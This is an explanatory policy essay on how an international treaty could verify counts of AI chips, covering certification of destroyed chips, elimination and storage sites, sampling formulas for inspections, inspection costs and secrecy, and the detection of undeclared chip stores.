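In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a counting rule that mostly avoids the question of failure rates. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs and require every group of chips with more than 16 H100e to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist today, but the counting rule could also be used in a more modest agreement.

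Under the rule, a broken, surplus or retired chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Each state must give the technical body a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, models, quantities and any serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

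In the example, the state would have reported about 246,000 losses after three years but would have only about 87,000 dead chips to hand over. The other 159,000 would stay on the register, and the state would have to produce them, working or not. The inspector would no longer need to know whether the true failure rate is 3% or 9%.

Requiring this certainty keeps dead chips on the register until an inspector has checked them, so the register overstates what the state can use. It gives an upper limit on the number of declared chips that still work, and anyone who used it to estimate a state's computing power would have to subtract the dead ones.

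Failure rates also matter when a state asks for replacements. The draft allows the treaty's governing council to limit yearly chip production to enough to replace ageing chips, plus modest growth. A state that loses 3% of its million chips a year but claims to lose 9% would ask for 90,000 new ones in the first year, when it needs 30,000. Tying replacements to certificates, which the draft doesn't do, would remove the incentive to exaggerate and give owners a reason to hand over their dead chips promptly.

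The rule would cover small collections of chips. Under a literal reading, 17 dead H100s on a recycler's shelf would be a cluster that the recycler must keep in a declared facility. The DumpsterCluster, with its 128 old V100s, would also count as a cluster. Its peak speed is 1% above the limit, and its total memory is well above the draft's separate memory limit.

Where workshops rely on dead modules for spares, a strict ban on salvage would also turn some repairable chips into permanent losses. The technical body could grant exceptions, but it would then have to track the salvaged parts.

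Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. This would work best for chips that are beyond repair, because an owner who can have an H100 repaired for a small fraction of its black-market price won't sell it for scrap value.

The draft presumes approval for chip sales between member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, partly because chips typically have a lifecycle of only "a few years". That is about how long a chip is used for frontier training, but the draft's rule on retired chips makes sense only if they can work for longer.

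### Storage sites, elimination sites and waiting periods

Baker's scheme would allow data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, declared storage sites and declared elimination sites, or on time-limited journeys between them. Elimination sites destroy chips, for example to recycle their metals. Inspectors would watch the destruction, and cameras or other unattended equipment would monitor the site.

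He suggests a waiting period as an alternative. Owners would have to store old chips until they were unusable or obsolete before destroying them, so a false report of destruction would matter little. But some A100s are more than six years old and still useful for running models, so the waiting period would have to be longer than that. The stored chips would need guards throughout, and the money saved on witnesses at the elimination site would go to paying them.

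Baker presents the scheme as an illustration, not a policy suggestion, to show that methods that have worked in nuclear arms control could verify a count of chips. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. Countries can still disagree about what counts as destroyed. In 2001, Russia questioned whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile under the START I treaty.

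A chip treaty would need to define clearly when a chip counts as gone. Workshops can repair a circuit board but not a cracked die, so a module with a smashed board may still be recoverable. Certification would have to cover the package that holds the processor and its memory, not only the board around it. Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

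### Matching a dead chip to its record

A certificate is useful only if the inspector knows which chip was destroyed. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that inspectors record the unique identifiers of chips in a data centre and compare them with the declared inventory. The precedents they cite include the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to each conduct 18 on-site inspections a year, some to confirm that weapons had been converted or eliminated.

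Basic serial numbers are a weak basis for confirming that a chip is gone, because they would not withstand a determined adversary, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The paper favours an identity built into the chip, such as a secret cryptographic key that the chip uses to prove which one it is. The H100 already has such a key, though it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a robust version would take one to three years to develop.

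A key of this kind is little help with a chip that won't switch on, such as the A100s that Delta's operators replaced. For many dead chips, inspectors would have to rely on physical marks or on records made while the chip still worked.

Those records would have to follow the chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of chips' owners and locations that owners update at each sale, documented custody throughout the supply chain, and inventory audits at chip factories. The audits would help measure attrition by establishing the starting number of chips and how many replacements have arrived. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so production is the easiest stage of the supply chain to monitor. Scher and Thiergart rate registers and factory inspections as feasible within a year, but their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response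 to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have little confidence in most of those estimates.

The draft treaty has similar rules for chips in transit. A state must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may observe the move. If the technical body applied these rules to every dead chip sent to a workshop, the example state would have about 80 moves a day, so owners would probably have to send chips in batches.

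Seals could reduce the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, puts numbered seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. If inspectors counted 1,000 retired chips into a crate and sealed it, they could later check one seal instead of 1,000 chips.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample can be very effective. Suppose a state lists the dead chips in a scrap pile, and a share *f* of the entries is false, meaning that the chip on the list is not in the pile. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors make *n* independent checks, then:

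*probability of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 5% of the entries are false, 59 checks find at least one of them with 95% probability, whether the pile holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. In the earlier example, about 65% of the reported losses are false, so three checks would be enough.

An agreement may care about the number of missing chips instead of the share. A fixed number is a smaller share of a bigger pile, so it takes more checks to find:

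| Chips in the pile | Missing chips | Share missing | Checks for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the full list, that the owner can't change the pile after learning which chips were chosen, and that a check always recognises a false entry. If checks recognised only half of the false entries, inspectors would need 119 checks instead of 59. The formula also treats the checks as independent, as if inspectors put each chip back before drawing the next. Baker, who uses a version of the same formula, notes that this slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

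Real lists also contain honest mistakes. If clerks mistyped 2% of the serial numbers, 59 checks would find at least one mismatch 70% of the time. So a single mismatch is a reason to count the whole pile, but it isn't proof of cheating.

Inspectors have to take the sample before the chips are destroyed, because they can't match melted chips against the list. That is why both the draft treaty and Baker's scheme have somebody present at the destruction.

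### What the checks would cost and reveal

Checking only the dead chips seems to require few inspectors. If inspectors spent five minutes on each of the 30,000 chips that fail in the first year of the example, they would need 2,500 hours, or a year's work for one or two people. Travel and running the elimination sites would add to that.

Checking the chips that still work is a much larger task. Baker considered a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist. He calculated that a 90% chance of detecting violations involving 10,000 to 100,000 of them would require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year. For 20 million chips, roughly the number of H100e in Epoch AI's sales database, the same formula gives about 4,600 checks a year to detect 10,000 violations.

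He also estimated that taking chips out of service for inspection would cost the world economy about three times as much, as a share of output, as interruptions from IAEA inspections do. He calls these estimates extremely rough, and they date from 2023, before most of today's chips existed. Inspecting a dead or retired chip wouldn't interrupt any work.

The more serious objection concerns secrecy. Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see on-site inspections as intrusive. Failure records by model and age would also reveal how many chips a company has and how old they are, which most companies don't publish. An inspectorate would have to keep these records confidential, as the IAEA does with the industrial secrets it learns.

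Baker replies that states have accepted greater intrusion before. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do, and Baker acknowledges that some of the risks from AI are still speculative. States may therefore tolerate less intrusion for an AI treaty.

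Scrapped chips are probably the easiest to verify without exposing secrets. A military data centre could send its dead chips to a shared elimination site, where foreign inspectors could watch them being destroyed without entering the data centre. The inspectors would still need another way to check the chips that remain inside. The draft treaty allows less foreign access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites.

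### Chips scrapped before the agreement

An inspector cannot witness the destruction of a chip that its owner shredded before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. So the rule that a chip counts until it is certified destroyed can work only from the day the register opens.

The uncertainty on that day could be as large as the false claims in the example. Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 working chips and its purchases have grown 1.6-fold a year. The steady-growth formula gives total purchases of about 1,064,000 chips if the state lost 3% a year, and about 1,191,000 if it lost 9%. An inspector who had perfect sales records but didn't know the loss rate could not tell whether about 127,000 chips had been scrapped or were missing from the declaration.

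Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to declare their clusters, and would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. Records from disposal firms would help explain the remaining gap between declarations and sales, though they are only weak evidence. The breakdown by model is also useful, because a state that says it scrapped thousands of H100s a year after buying them has more to explain than one that says it scrapped most of its V100s, as many owners have.

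Some of this gap will always remain, so negotiators would have to agree on how large an unexplained difference they can accept. Owners could narrow the gap by starting now to record the serial numbers of chips they scrap, before any treaty requires it.

### Stores that draw no power

A store of retired chips gives off no heat and uses almost no electricity. This causes little difficulty if the store is declared, because inspectors can count and seal its contents. When inspectors can't otherwise be sure what chips are doing, the draft treaty also requires continuous verification that the chips remain off.

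An undeclared store of chips is harder to find. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different tools would be to foreign inspectors looking for chip clusters of various sizes. Their ratings are for clusters in general, and the last column adds whether each tool still works when the chips are switched off.

| Tool | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | Works on chips that are off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
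| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not rated as useful | Hardly, as it relies on heat and power equipment |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Very useful | Not rated as useful | Not rated as useful | No |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Yes |
| Physical inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Yes, if inspectors know where to look |
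| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Yes |

Inspectors are left with records and people, and the history of nuclear inspections suggests that people matter a great deal. Baker recounts that the IAEA's early system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Of the four states where the agency later investigated secret nuclear facilities, three came to its attention mainly through tips from intelligence agencies. Uranium enrichment also scatters particles that nuclear inspectors can detect at some distance, an advantage that chip inspectors lack.

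It would be dangerous for inspectors to wait until somebody switches on chips held in storage. By the draft treaty's estimate, 100,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training in about three hours, so the 159,000 missing chips in the example would need less than two hours.

But the state would first have to install them. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 159,000 H100s need about 200 megawatts of power, along with servers, cooling and a fast network. Building a new site of that size takes months or years, and satellites can see the construction and the power lines, so the warning time would be the time it takes to build the site. The state could instead use existing data centres, which have power and cooling, so it also matters that inspectors regularly count the chips there, as Baker's scheme requires.
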